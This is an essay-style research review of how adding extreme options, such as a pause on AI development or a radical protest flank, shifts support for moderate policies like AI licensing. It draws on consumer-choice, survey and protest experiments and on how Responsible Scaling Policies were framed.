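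Options may also differ in kind instead of degree. *When Consumers Go to Extremes*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes three studies that Gourville and Soman ran with different groups of shoppers. They argue that the tendency to avoid extremes can reverse as the number of options grows, and that it depends on whether the options vary along shared dimensions, such as price and processor speed. AI proposals often don't share dimensions, so a list of measures such as a licence, a duty to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers has no obvious middle.

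### Outside the product table

Simonson acknowledged in 1989 that his menus were artificially simple. He described each television only by a price and a picture-quality score, whereas a real shopper can look at the screen. In 2014 this simplicity became the subject of a serious dispute about the attraction effect. For *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick and colleagues ran tests in which people could experience the options, see them directly or learn about them without numbers. The participants included university students and picnickers at a Fourth of July celebration. Lang (2026) recounts in *Context effects in consumer decision-making* that both this group and Yang and Lynn found the attraction effect mainly when the options were abstract and numerical. Attempts to reproduce earlier attraction effects, including two of Simonson and Tversky's, with more natural materials also failed.

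Defenders of the effect replied that these studies had their own limitations. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) describes the attraction effect as large when people see numbers or graphs of numbers, and states that it is unclear why the effect appears only in particular domains.

The compromise effect seems less exposed to this criticism. The students in the camera study saw pictures and ordinary catalogue descriptions, and the 2016 meta-analysis found that non-numerical attributes made extremeness aversion more likely. The effect also appears outside shopping. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood and colleagues (2013) found compromise, attraction and similarity effects in a single perceptual task. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) studied 5,279 people who adjusted a starting number to reach an estimate. People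 were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when it was close to the maximum the experimenters allowed, even though that maximum was plainly irrelevant to the answer. Economists who use menus of gambles to measure attitudes to risk also have to allow for the compromise effect, and Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) do so in *Measuring and controlling for the compromise effect when estimating risk preference parameters*.

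The compromise effect still appears when people spend their own money, though paying seems to weaken it. *Experimental evidence of context-dependent preferences in risk-free settings* (Kroll, Müller and Vogt, 2010) found the effect in binding laboratory purchases. When experienced consumers chose between real brands, the effect was significantly weaker if they had to pay than if the choice was hypothetical.

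Simonson and Tversky also mention that Williams-Sonoma, an American kitchenware retailer, sold a bread-making machine for $275 and later added a slightly larger one for $429. Few people bought the larger machine, but sales of the $275 one almost doubled. This is suggestive, but there was no comparison group, and bread machines might have been growing more popular anyway.

Lang reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects, published over more than 40 years in 30 leading marketing journals. The experiments have become more realistic since 2015, when researchers proposed guidelines for them, but most are still not realistic enough, mainly because participants' choices have no real consequences. Lang still concludes that the compromise and attraction effects have the most solid support of the 15, since both have been demonstrated in several real-world settings. The compromise effect is real, but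 experiments with hypothetical products are a poor guide to its size when something is at stake.

### From products to policies

The main weakness of the consumer experiments is that the choices were hypothetical, so participants neither received nor paid for the product they picked. This matters less for predicting opinion polls, because someone who picks licensing in a poll doesn't receive or pay for it either. The effect may be weaker for a legislator whose vote could end her career, since she, like a real shopper, faces consequences for her choice.

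AI policies also lack the fixed order that Simonson gave the options in his experiments. Someone who cares mostly about government power might put a pause and licensing close together at one end, so adding the pause would give her little reason to think better of licensing. The meta-analysis found stronger effects when options had more attributes, but an experimenter can make sure that one option lies between the others on every attribute.

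Students also have little reason to favor a 280-square-inch grill before comparing it with others, whereas many citizens have a party, an employer or a cause that affects how they judge an AI law before they look at the alternatives. A compromise has little appeal for someone who thinks that preventing human extinction outweighs everything else and will choose whichever policy seems safest, or for someone who considers the danger imaginary and will choose the least restrictive. The people most likely to respond to a new option are those who care about both safety and innovation and can't decide between them. Their share probably differs between the general public and the people who follow AI policy closely.

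In a consumer experiment, the researcher controls the whole menu, and participants have no obvious reason to wonder why an option is on it. In politics, the people who propose options usually want something, and others may point that out. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Simonson and two co-authors suggest that people may be uncomfortable with their habit of avoiding extremes once they become aware of it. An opponent of licensing could try to weaken the effect by telling voters that the pause is only there to make licensing look reasonable. Opponents can also add options. If an industry group responds to the proposed pause by campaigning for a ban on all AI regulation, voluntary commitments and licensing both end up between two extremes, and we cannot predict from experiments with three cameras which of them would gain.

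## Survey experiments on policies and candidates

Political scientists have run experiments that are much closer to AI policy than the ones with cameras and grills. The most direct is Simonovits (2017), *Centrist by Comparison*, which reports six survey experiments in three studies. Respondents compared a moderate liberal policy with a moderate conservative policy on the same issue, and some also saw an extreme policy on one side. Those respondents saw the moderate policy on that side as more centrist and were more likely to support it.

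### Adding an extreme policy to a survey

In the first two studies, which contained four of the six experiments, the added policy was either extremely liberal or extremely conservative. The third study also had a group that saw both extremes. Respondents in the first two studies placed the policies and themselves on the same scale, and Simonovits used their answers to calculate which moderate policy each person saw as nearer to their own view:

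closeness to the moderate liberal policy = distance to the moderate conservative policy − distance to the moderate liberal policy

As an example of the range effect combined with spatial voting, suppose a woman places herself at 4 on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative), the moderate liberal policy at 2 and the moderate conservative one at 7. Her distances from the two policies are 2 and 3, so her closeness to the liberal policy, measured as the difference between them, is 1. If an extreme liberal proposal makes the moderate liberal policy seem to be at 3, her closeness to it rises to 2, although her own view hasn't changed.

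Simonovits found no evidence that seeing an extreme policy changed people's own positions. This counts somewhat against the theory that people learn from the range of options they are shown, because respondents who took an extreme proposal as a sign that the problem was serious should have moved towards it. Small experiments can miss small shifts, but the result is a reason to doubt that merely mentioning a pause will make people want one.

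Simonovits had people rank the policies, then compared only how they ranked the two moderate ones. This measure includes people who choose the new option, whom the relative share used in consumer experiments leaves out. The difference matters, as in the earlier spatial-voting example with light, middle and strict policies at 2, 5 and 8 points of safety.

| Situation | Light is first choice | Middle is first choice | Strict is first choice | Rank middle above light |
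|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and middle only | 35% | 65% | – | 65% |
| Strict added, no range effect | 35% | 30% | 35% | 65% |
| Strict added, middle seems to provide 4 points | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |

Without a range effect, adding the strict policy cannot change how anyone ranks the light and middle policies, so the last column stays at 65%. If that figure rises, some people now compare those two policies differently, as Simonovits found for his moderate policies.

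But the third row also shows that such a rise can happen without any gain in first choices. Middle gains people from light but loses just as many to strict, which gains the most. If people respond to AI policies this way, a proposed pause would help licensing in a final vote against voluntary commitments, but might not help it in a poll where people could pick the pause. The gains and losses are equal only because the example spreads people evenly. If more people had ideals near 3 than near 6, middle would gain more people than it lost.

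Simonovits ran several small studies instead of one large one so that the results would not depend on a particular issue or sample. But the size of the effect differed between respondents from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and those from a survey run by the polling company YouGov. The Mechanical Turk samples contained too many liberals, and their respondents may also have read the questions more carefully. Simonovits could not tell which of these caused the difference.

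He would also expect no effect in a sample containing only people with extreme views, because someone at 0 on the scale prefers the moderate liberal policy whether it seems to be at 2 or at 3.

### Numbers, gambles and Ross Perot

Twenty years earlier, Herne (1997), in *Decoy alternatives in policy choices*, tested both the attraction effect and the compromise effect, and found that an extra option could reverse people's preferences between two government programmes. The programmes were highly stylised, with numerical scores on several dimensions. Simonovits considers it unclear how far her results apply to simpler and more prominent issues. That doubt is more serious for the attraction effect, which Frederick and colleagues, in *The Limits of Attraction*, found mainly with abstract, numerical options.

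Real stakes do not seem to remove these effects. Herne (1999) repeated the test with gambles for real money, and both kinds of added option still increased the chance that people chose the target. Castillo used higher incentives and stricter controls and also found an attraction effect in choices between gambles, but it was smaller than earlier studies had reported. Castillo also found a range effect, which worked against the attraction effect, so widening the range of options does not always help the option a campaigner favors.

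The 1992 presidential election, in which Ross Perot ran as an independent against George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton, provides a less artificial example. According to Hedgcock, Rao and Chen, a 1995 study of this and another election by Pan, O'Curry and Pitts found evidence that Perot's entry helped whichever of the two main candidates people saw as more similar to him. Simple vote-splitting would have hurt that candidate.

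Perot is a poor stand-in for an extreme policy, though. He campaigned on cutting the deficit and opposing a free-trade agreement with Mexico, so he wasn't at either end of the usual left–right spectrum. He also won about 19% of the vote, so many people wanted him for his own sake. The result suggests that resembling a new option can be an advantage, but it doesn't show that being in the middle is.

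### Candidates beside a more extreme rival

Most of the follow-up research has used candidates instead of policies. The closest work to Simonovits's by other researchers is Wang and Chen (2018), *Extreme Candidates as the Beneficent Spoiler*, which used one survey experiment in the United States and one in Taiwan to test whether a radical candidate hurts or helps the moderate on the same side. Wang and Chen point out that many people still blame Ralph Nader, who ran to the left of Al Gore in 2000, for Gore's loss to George W. Bush. Their experiments instead supported the idea that a radical can win votes for the moderate by making the moderate look more moderate.

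An earlier version of the work, *Radical Candidate Anchoring the Moderate* (2016), used the main dividing line in Taiwanese elections, whether the island should move towards unification with China or towards independence. Wang and Chen expected the moderate candidate to gain mostly among moderate voters, so they predicted that letting a radical run would help a mainstream party only where there were enough moderates.

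*The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions*, by Waismel-Manor and Simonovits, reports three survey experiments in Israel. People consistently saw candidates as more centrist when a more extreme candidate appeared beside them. This repeats the first half of Simonovits's finding in another country, although he took part in both studies. There is now fairly good evidence that adding an extreme candidate changes where people place a moderate one, but weaker evidence that it changes how they vote.

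Extreme proposals could also be less risky for moderates than extreme candidates are. Voters could choose only one presidential candidate, so a vote for Nader could not go to Gore. Legislators usually vote yes or no on one bill at a time, so a senator who prefers a pause can still vote for licensing once the pause has failed. Votes would split only if supporters of a pause refused to back licensing because they thought it too weak.

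### A penalty for extremes is not a bonus for the middle

Candidates seem to lose support when they take extreme positions. Amsalem and Zoizner (2024), in *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences*, tested this in preregistered conjoint experiments with 2,006 people in the United States and 1,999 in Israel. Participants judged invented candidates whose characteristics the researchers varied at random. Some candidates proposed radical solutions to social problems, and some spoke in a rigid and dogmatic way. Extremity reduced support by 16 percentage points on average, and people penalised extreme candidates from their own party as well as from the other one.

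Spatial voting predicts such a penalty even if the menu of options has no effect, so this result doesn't prove that the middle option has an advantage. To detect a bonus for the middle, a study must offer the same moderate candidate against the same rival, with and without an extreme candidate as a third option. Amsalem and Zoizner asked whether being extreme helps a candidate, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those of Wang and Chen.

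A group that campaigns for a pause could easily lose support and still make another group's licensing bill look more reasonable. The group would find it harder to help its own licensing bill this way. Amsalem and Zoizner also found that people react separately to a candidate's positions and style, so a campaigner might lose less support for proposing a pause by sounding less dogmatic about it.

The size of the penalty may depend on whether people believe that a position's supporters are committed to it. Balcells, Martínez and vanderWilden (2025), in *Discounting extreme positions*, argue that far-right parties suffer less for their extreme positions when others treat them as normal parties, because moderate voters then doubt that the parties are committed to those positions. They tested this with a survey experiment. Similarly, if people assume that the sponsors of a proposed pause would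 settle for licensing, they may not punish the sponsors much, but they may also not count the pause as a serious option when they judge how strict licensing is.

### When people prefer the extreme

Some people prefer extreme candidates to moderate ones. Hussein, Tormala and Wheeler, in *Why Do People Choose Extreme Candidates*, studied how this preference depends on "identity relevance", meaning how far people see their opinion on an issue as part of who they are. Dolan (2025), in *Linking personal identity to political issues predicts a preference for extreme candidates*, describes their six studies. In the first, 399 Democrats read about a fictional candidate for Congress with either moderate or extreme views on climate change. The more central the issue was to people's identity, the more they liked the extreme candidate and the less they liked the moderate one. A second study, of 349 people,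 found the same pattern for abortion, gun control, immigration, climate change and transgender rights.

Those two studies show only a correlation, since people who care intensely about the climate may differ in other ways. The later studies changed identity relevance directly. When 584 Democrats read about their party's priorities, those who read that corn subsidies were a priority saw the subject as more relevant to their identity, took more extreme positions on it, and more strongly preferred candidates who wanted radical changes.

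In another study, 752 people heard of a made-up ballot measure, Prop DW, but learned nothing about what it would do. Those who believed their party had taken a position on it formed more extreme attitudes and preferred more extreme candidates. In the last two studies, people talked with a language model about how their views on corn subsidies related to their values. This also moved them towards extreme candidates, even when the comparison group had discussed corn subsidies with the model too, but without the questions about identity.

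These findings are consistent with an average penalty of 16 points if most people tie little of their identity to most issues. AI regulation is probably one such issue for many citizens. The Prop DW study suggests that this could change quickly if the parties took clear and opposing positions, even among people who had never read a bill. A pause might then attract the people campaigners had hoped to move towards licensing. However, all six studies concern choices within a person's own party, and none tested the effect of adding an option.

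Whether people call themselves moderates is also a poor predictor of whether they want the middle option. Strength In Numbers (2026), a publication on polling and elections, used a language model to classify people's written descriptions of their ideal political party, and found that many self-described moderates did not describe especially moderate goals. It also reports that generic moderation by candidates affects swing voters too little and too inconsistently to be of practical use as campaign advice. A person who wants strict rules for AI and low taxes may land in the middle on a survey without wanting a compromise on either issue.

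### Making people notice an issue

An extreme proposal could help a moderate one just by getting people to think about safety. In *Voting Under Salience Bias and Strategic Extremism*, Bilgin and Destan (2024) assume that people give more weight to an issue when the candidates differ a lot on it. They asked a representative sample of 604 adults in Turkey to vote in one of four versions of an imaginary election between a candidate who was stronger on climate and one who was stronger on defence.

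| Issues with extreme, opposing proposals | Vote for the climate candidate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 35% |
| Climate | 54% |
| Defence | 23% |
| Both | 37% |

Bilgin and Destan conclude that politicians can gain votes by taking extreme positions on their strongest issue. But their experiment changed both candidates' positions at once. In the version with extreme climate proposals, one candidate promised urgent solutions and the other saw no need to do anything. Some of the 19-point gain could have come from people who disliked the second candidate's position, and they might have chosen the first candidate even if that candidate had stayed moderate.

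The evidence that attention caused the change is also indirect. People who said they had considered climate proposals were 21 points more likely to vote for the climate candidate, but they said so after voting and may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

Bilgin and Destan also have a mathematical model of a third candidate whom nobody votes for. In the model, a voter scores each candidate by adding the logarithms of the candidate's proposed spending on two issues, with extra weight on the issue where that spending is further, in percentage terms, from the average of all candidates.

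Suppose the issues are growth and safety, and each candidate's score gives double weight to the issue on which that candidate is further from the average. Candidate A offers 5 units of growth and 11 of safety, and candidate B offers 15 and 9. Both are 50% from the average on growth and 10% from it on safety, so growth counts double and B leads by 7.6 to 5.6. Now add candidate C, who offers no growth and 160 units of safety. C's score is infinitely low, so C gets no votes, but the averages change to 6.7 for growth and 60 for safety. A is now 25% from the average on growth and 82% from it on safety, so safety counts double for A, whose score rises to 6.4. B's score stays at 7.6 because B is still further from the average on growth. B remains ahead, but A's chance of winning improves.

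The weakness of this argument is that A now stands out for having far less safety than the average. In the model, that attention helps A, but a real voter might notice how timid A looks beside C and mark A down. Bilgin and Destan did not test the effect of the third candidate in their experiment. They speculate that Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren may have helped Joe Biden in 2020 by drawing attention away from Donald Trump's issues.

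The idea is still worth testing for AI because it makes a different prediction from the compromise effect. If licensing gains support over voluntary commitments because people are paying attention to safety, news of a serious AI accident should help it just as a proposed pause would. If licensing gains support because it is the middle option, the pause should help it more than the accident does. A researcher could compare the two by showing some people a news story about an accident and others the pause proposal.

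### A debate that lasts for years

People in a survey experiment usually see a proposal once and answer within minutes. Simonovits compares the extreme policies in his experiments to weak frames that people encounter repeatedly, which earlier research found had very little effect on attitudes. These results don't show whether a licensing law that looked more moderate at first would still look more moderate a month later, or whether people would get used to hearing about a pause and stop treating it as the far end of the range. Repetition could also make a pause seem respectable, or annoy people and turn them against similar proposals.

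In late 2026 an experimenter would also struggle to find people who had never heard of a pause. Someone in the comparison group who has read about the Sanders–Casar bill already has an extreme option in mind when the survey asks about licensing. The experiment would then measure the effect of reminding people about a pause, which could be close to zero even if the original proposal had changed the debate a lot.

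Most of Simonovits's experiments added an extreme policy on only one side, but opponents in a real debate can answer with one of their own. In *Mutual Party Extremism*, Welch (2026) presents a model in which a party can remain extreme only if the other side is extreme too. In this model, a small shift towards moderation among one side's voters can eliminate extreme candidates on both sides, and a small rise in polarisation on the more moderate side can produce radical candidates on both. If AI politics works like this, the extremes on each side depend on each other, and an experiment that moves one and keeps the other fixed describes a situation that might not last.

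If party leaders took opposing sides on licensing, that could change the results more than the set of proposals people see. A more informative experiment would follow the same people for several months, show randomly chosen groups different sets of proposals more than once, and vary which party supports each proposal. It would ask people to place licensing on a scale, to choose between licensing and voluntary commitments, and to pick their favourite from the full list, because an extreme proposal could change the first two answers without changing the third.

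## Experiments and field surveys on radical activists and moderate groups

The public hears about a pause from the people who campaign for it, and their behaviour may affect support for groups that want something milder. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the effect, good or bad, that a movement's radical wing has on support for its moderate wing. The term comes from Haines, who studied the funding of American civil-rights organisations in 1984. According to Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, Haines concluded that more radical Black organisations led white donors to give more money to moderate ones such as the NAACP.

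Historical cases can mislead, though, because cause and effect may be reversed. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that radicals may turn to extreme tactics because a moderate group is already winning the public's attention. Radicals would then appear alongside successful moderates in the historical record even if the radicals had not contributed to that success. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads about the radicals.

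### Contrast and association

Radical activists could affect how people see a moderate group in two opposing ways. In a contrast effect, the radicals change people's standard of what is extreme, so the moderate group looks more reasonable. This is the range effect applied to organisations instead of policies. In an association effect, people's dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone on the same side, including the moderate group. Both effects can happen in the same person, so an experiment usually measures only which is stronger.

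In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five, they also supported its cause less. People judged the tactics immoral, felt less connected to the movement and identified with it less.

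Even liberals, who might have made allowances for the activists, gave less support to anti-Trump protesters who had blocked carloads of Trump supporters on their way to a campaign event, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. These activists believed such tactics would increase popular support.

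These experiments measured support for the movement that used the extreme tactics. To measure how those tactics affect support for a separate, moderate group, researchers have to show people both groups.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,772 people in total. Everyone read about one group and then about a second, moderate group from the same movement. The first group had either moderate or radical demands and used either moderate or radical tactics, which made four versions. The description of the second group was the same in all four.

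The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. The moderate demands were better conditions on factory farms and lower meat consumption, and the radical demand was an end to the use of animals for food and other products. Activists with moderate tactics held marches and teach-ins. Those with radical tactics blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and the radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Activists with radical tactics damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

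Radical tactics by one group increased support for a moderate group. Support for the moderate animal-rights group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and support for the moderate climate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. The effect was statistically significant but small, about 0.14 standard deviations in each case. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who had not about 54% of the time.

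Radical demands made no detectable difference to support for the moderate group. This matters for AI policy because a call for a pause is a demand. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence after a threat against OpenAI's offices. A peaceful campaign for a pause therefore most closely matches the third row of this table, where the first group has radical demands and moderate tactics.

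| First group | Support for the moderate animal-rights group (out of 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

In both experiments, support is higher in the third row than in the first, by 0.22 points out of 7 and by 1.8 out of 100. With roughly 280 and 410 people reading each version, gains that small could easily be due to chance. But the experiments can't rule out that a radical demand helps moderates as much as radical tactics do.

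The demands may have had less effect than the tactics partly because the radical and moderate demands differed less. In the climate experiment, people rated the radical tactics at 72 out of 100 for radicalness and the moderate tactics at 26. They rated the radical demand at 66 and the "moderate" demand, a 15-year phase-out, at 40. Simpson and colleagues also suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good. People might take a bill in Congress more seriously than a mission statement. Simonovits found that extreme proposals alone could help moderate ones, but his respondents judged policies, not the groups behind them.

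In the animal-rights experiment, radical demands also reduced support for the group that made them from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice as much as radical tactics did. If AI is similar, an organisation that calls for a pause could lose a lot of support without giving moderate organisations any benefit that a survey could detect.

Two features of the design probably make a contrast effect more likely. People read about the second group immediately after the first, when the difference between them was most obvious. In ordinary life, days or weeks might pass between news of the two groups, and by then people might remember only that some animal-rights activists had behaved badly. The experiments also compared a radical first group with a moderate one, rather than with no first group, so they show what happens when radicals replace moderates, which is not quite the same as adding radicals to a movement.

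The results also fit the contrast explanation in that people saw the moderate group's tactics as less radical after reading about radical ones, and they identified with the group more. However, the researchers measured these perceptions but did not vary them, so people may have identified with the group because they supported it. The climate experiment also gave slight evidence that association with radicals reduced support for the moderate group. Radical tactics made people think that others supported the moderate group, and once the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining effect on people's own support was negative.

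### Gains for moderates and losses for radicals

In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) also studied how the contrast affects the radicals. They ran two studies, one with 485 people in the UK and one with 455 in the US. Each person read one version of an invented newspaper article about two protest groups. In the first version both groups were peaceful, in the second both were violent, and in the third the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one violent. This let the researchers compare responses to the peaceful group when the other group was peaceful and when it was violent, and do the same for the violent group, without changing the description of the group's own actions.

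The British article was about a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. The violent activists harassed people who would not sign a petition, and a security guard was hurt at their demonstration. The American article was about fracking, and the violent activists rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. The table shows average support on a seven-point scale.

| Study | Peaceful group beside a peaceful one | Peaceful group beside a violent one | Violent group beside a violent one | Violent group beside a peaceful one |
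|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.36 | 4.12 | 2.07 | 1.86 |
| US | 3.56 | 3.83 | 2.70 | 1.91 |

In the UK, the peaceful group gained half a standard deviation from having a violent partner, and the violent group's loss was not statistically significant. In the US, the violent group lost 0.54 standard deviations from having a peaceful partner, and the peaceful group's gain was not statistically significant.

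Dasch and colleagues report that both halves of the effect appear in both countries if they adjust for each person's support for the other group. I would not rely much on that adjustment. People who like one group tend to like the other, and violence reduces support for the group that uses it. Someone who still supports the violent group therefore probably supports the whole movement unusually strongly. Comparing that person with someone who supports a peaceful group equally will make the moderates appear to gain support even if the violence did not help them.

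The British result also doesn't fit the usual account of contrast. Readers rated the peaceful group as slightly more radical and violent when its partner was violent (2.32 out of 7, against 2.08), as association predicts, yet they supported it more. In the US the two ratings were about the same. Perhaps the violent group made people value peaceful protest more without changing how radical it seemed.

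*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British comparison with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the peaceful group (0.03 standard deviations). The sample was large enough to give a good chance of detecting an effect as big as the original one, but far too small to test for the smaller effect that Simpson and colleagues found, which would need about 1,600 people.

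*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger, preregistered experiment in France. A representative sample of 8,001 people read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. There was no evidence that the extreme protests increased support for a more moderate climate group, and with a sample that large, low statistical power is an unlikely explanation.

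A 2025 review of research on radical flanks by Chamberlain and Madsen found that many studies report a benefit for moderates, but that harm seems more likely when the radicals are violent, according to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. This fits poorly with the experiments above, in which moderates gained most clearly beside activists who threw stones or injured a guard. People may react very differently to reading about violence by an invented group than to living through a wave of real violence.

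### Before and after a motorway blockade

Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in the week of 7 November 2022 by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew about the plan in advance and commissioned YouGov to survey 1,741 people just before the protests. YouGov reached 1,415 of them again afterwards. The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation.

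Between the two surveys, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. Social Change Lab calls this a clear positive radical flank effect. The journal version by Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) has a more cautious title, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Simpson also led the experiments described above, so the field and laboratory evidence are not fully independent.

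A before-and-after survey can show that opinion changed, but not why, unless it includes a comparison group that missed the protests. There was no such group because the blockade was national news. COP27, the United Nations climate conference, ran from 6 to 18 November and could have raised support for Friends of the Earth by itself. Answering the first survey may also have made people pay more attention to news about both organisations.

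Comparing people whose awareness grew by different amounts is more informative, but it still shows only a correlation. Someone who followed the climate news more closely that fortnight could have heard more about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to Friends of the Earth, without one causing the other. Social Change Lab replies that a general interest in climate should also have raised these people's support for climate policies. Support for those policies did rise overall, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others. This is a reasonable reply to the objection about COP27, but it doesn't account for news stories that mentioned both organisations.

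Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Even if this link is entirely causal, it explains only about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09) of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or a third. Surveying people several times before the protests would have shown whether support was already rising. Surveying some new people afterwards would have shown whether taking the first survey had affected people's later answers.

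### Seeing two groups or one

Contrast should be stronger when people see the radicals and the moderates as separate. *They're going too far* reports the best test of this, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people. A radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them. People saw the moderates who kept their distance as less radical and identified with them more.

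In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the moderate group gained support without criticising anybody, so public criticism isn't always necessary. Knowing that the groups have split may not be enough to increase support for the moderates. Dasch and colleagues told their American readers that the two groups had once been a single movement and had divided over tactics, and theirs was the study in which the moderates' gain was not significant. Mentioning this shared past may have linked the groups in readers' minds as much as it separated them.

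Opponents and journalists also influence whether people see radicals and moderates as one group or two. An industry group opposing a licensing bill could describe the bill's supporters and the people calling for a pause as a single movement. Simpson and colleagues expect that this kind of tactic would weaken or even reverse the benefit to moderates if people believed it. The University of Hamburg reports that German newspapers and broadcasters usually linked the climate group Fridays for Future to its demands, but covered Last Generation, a climate group that blocks roads, mainly in terms of extremism and crime. Audiences could easily tell the two groups apart from that coverage, but they might learn little about what Last Generation wanted.

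Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) note in *Do Words Matter?* that people may also encounter only one group at a time in everyday news. To test the effect of a single report, they had 1,907 people in the UK read about one climate protest, moderate or radical, and then decide whether to give a climate charity some of the money they had earned in a counting task. When the report was neutral in tone, people tended to see the radical protest as less acceptable and less effective, and those who did tended to give less. Moderates couldn't look better by comparison because the report didn't mention any.

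To benefit from the contrast, a campaigner for licensing might therefore have to criticise the people calling for a pause, some of whom may be allies. AI safety advocates disagree about whether pause campaigns help more moderate AI policies at all.

### A sympathetic or sceptical audience

Dasch and colleagues expected radical flanks to matter mainly to people who already sympathised with the cause, since opponents would not join or fund either group. In their American study, sympathisers gave the peaceful group about half a point more support when its partner was violent, while sceptics gave it no extra support. But the difference between sympathisers and sceptics was not statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that the moderates' gain depends on sympathy for the cause.

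In the Just Stop Oil surveys, people who became more aware of the group tended to become less supportive of climate policies if they identified little with Friends of the Earth, and more supportive if they identified with it strongly. The drop in support would worry campaigners, but the difference could be chance. Simpson and colleagues, who recruited equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents for their first experiment, found that party made no difference to the effect in either experiment.

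Party affiliation may be a poor predictor of sympathy for AI regulation, so these results are hard to apply to AI policy. A researcher would do better to ask people how worried they are about AI before showing them any campaign.

### Support for a group, a cause or a policy

Many apparent contradictions in this research arise because studies measure different outcomes. A protest can damage the group behind it, help a more moderate group and leave opinion on the policy unchanged. Simpson and colleagues found this combination of effects, with support for climate policies no lower among people who had read about radical tactics.

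Radical protest can increase concern about a cause even when it reduces support for the activists. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two 2025 experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint, outside a fossil-fuel company or at a shopping centre. The blockade reduced support for the activists regardless of the target. In the UK experiment, it also made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act, and the researchers found no loss of support for the wider movement.

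Results for specific policies are less encouraging:

- In Germany, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, compared a protest in a park beside the transport ministry with one that blocked the street next to it. People judged the blockade more harshly, but their support for the protesters' demands hardly changed. The sample came from social media and a university mailing list, and may have been unusually sympathetic.
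- In Denmark, people who saw activists block a road to protest against new motorways became more likely to support new motorways, according to University of Copenhagen (2025). They also tended to rank climate change as a more important issue after seeing coverage of disruptive protests.
- In France, the 8,001-person experiment found that extreme protests reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies, and that the more extreme protests did more damage.

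Results from field studies are also mixed. Social Change Lab reports that surveys around an earlier round of Just Stop Oil protests, in April 2022, found no loss of support for climate policies. Dasch and colleagues cite a study in which conservatives expressed more support for the main policy goals of Black Lives Matter if there had been both peaceful and violent protests nearby. They also cite one in which the Green Party won fewer votes where environmental sabotage had taken place.

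A rise in the popularity of organisations that support licensing would help the policy only if it also brought votes for the bill. The Danish result also raises the possibility that a disruptive campaign for a pause might make people more worried about AI but less willing to accept a pause, and that some of them might then turn to licensing. An experiment could test this by showing people such a campaign and asking them separately how dangerous they think AI is, whether they support a pause and whether they support the licensing law.

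## Voluntary scaling frameworks presented as a middle ground

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, published an explanation of the idea. The first advantage it listed was that RSPs offered "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted measures such as a moratorium on development, and people who thought it was too early to worry about catastrophe.

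Documents like this show how a policy's promoters chose to present it and which alternatives they wanted readers to compare it with, but they can't establish whether a middle position wins support, which an experiment could test.

### A phrase that lasted a month

On 26 October 2023 the group edited its explanation. In the new version, METR makes most of the same arguments in more guarded terms.

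| Subject | September version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| First advantage listed | "A pragmatic middle ground" | "Broad appeal" |
| Expected benefit | One of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major catastrophes | Much less risk than "business as usual", though voluntary commitments will not be enough |
| Regulation | RSPs can be a testbed for later rules | The same, but RSPs are not a substitute for regulation "now or in the future" |
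| What adopting an RSP signals | The developer will notice when scaling is too dangerous and react | Ideally, how likely the developer is to notice and react |

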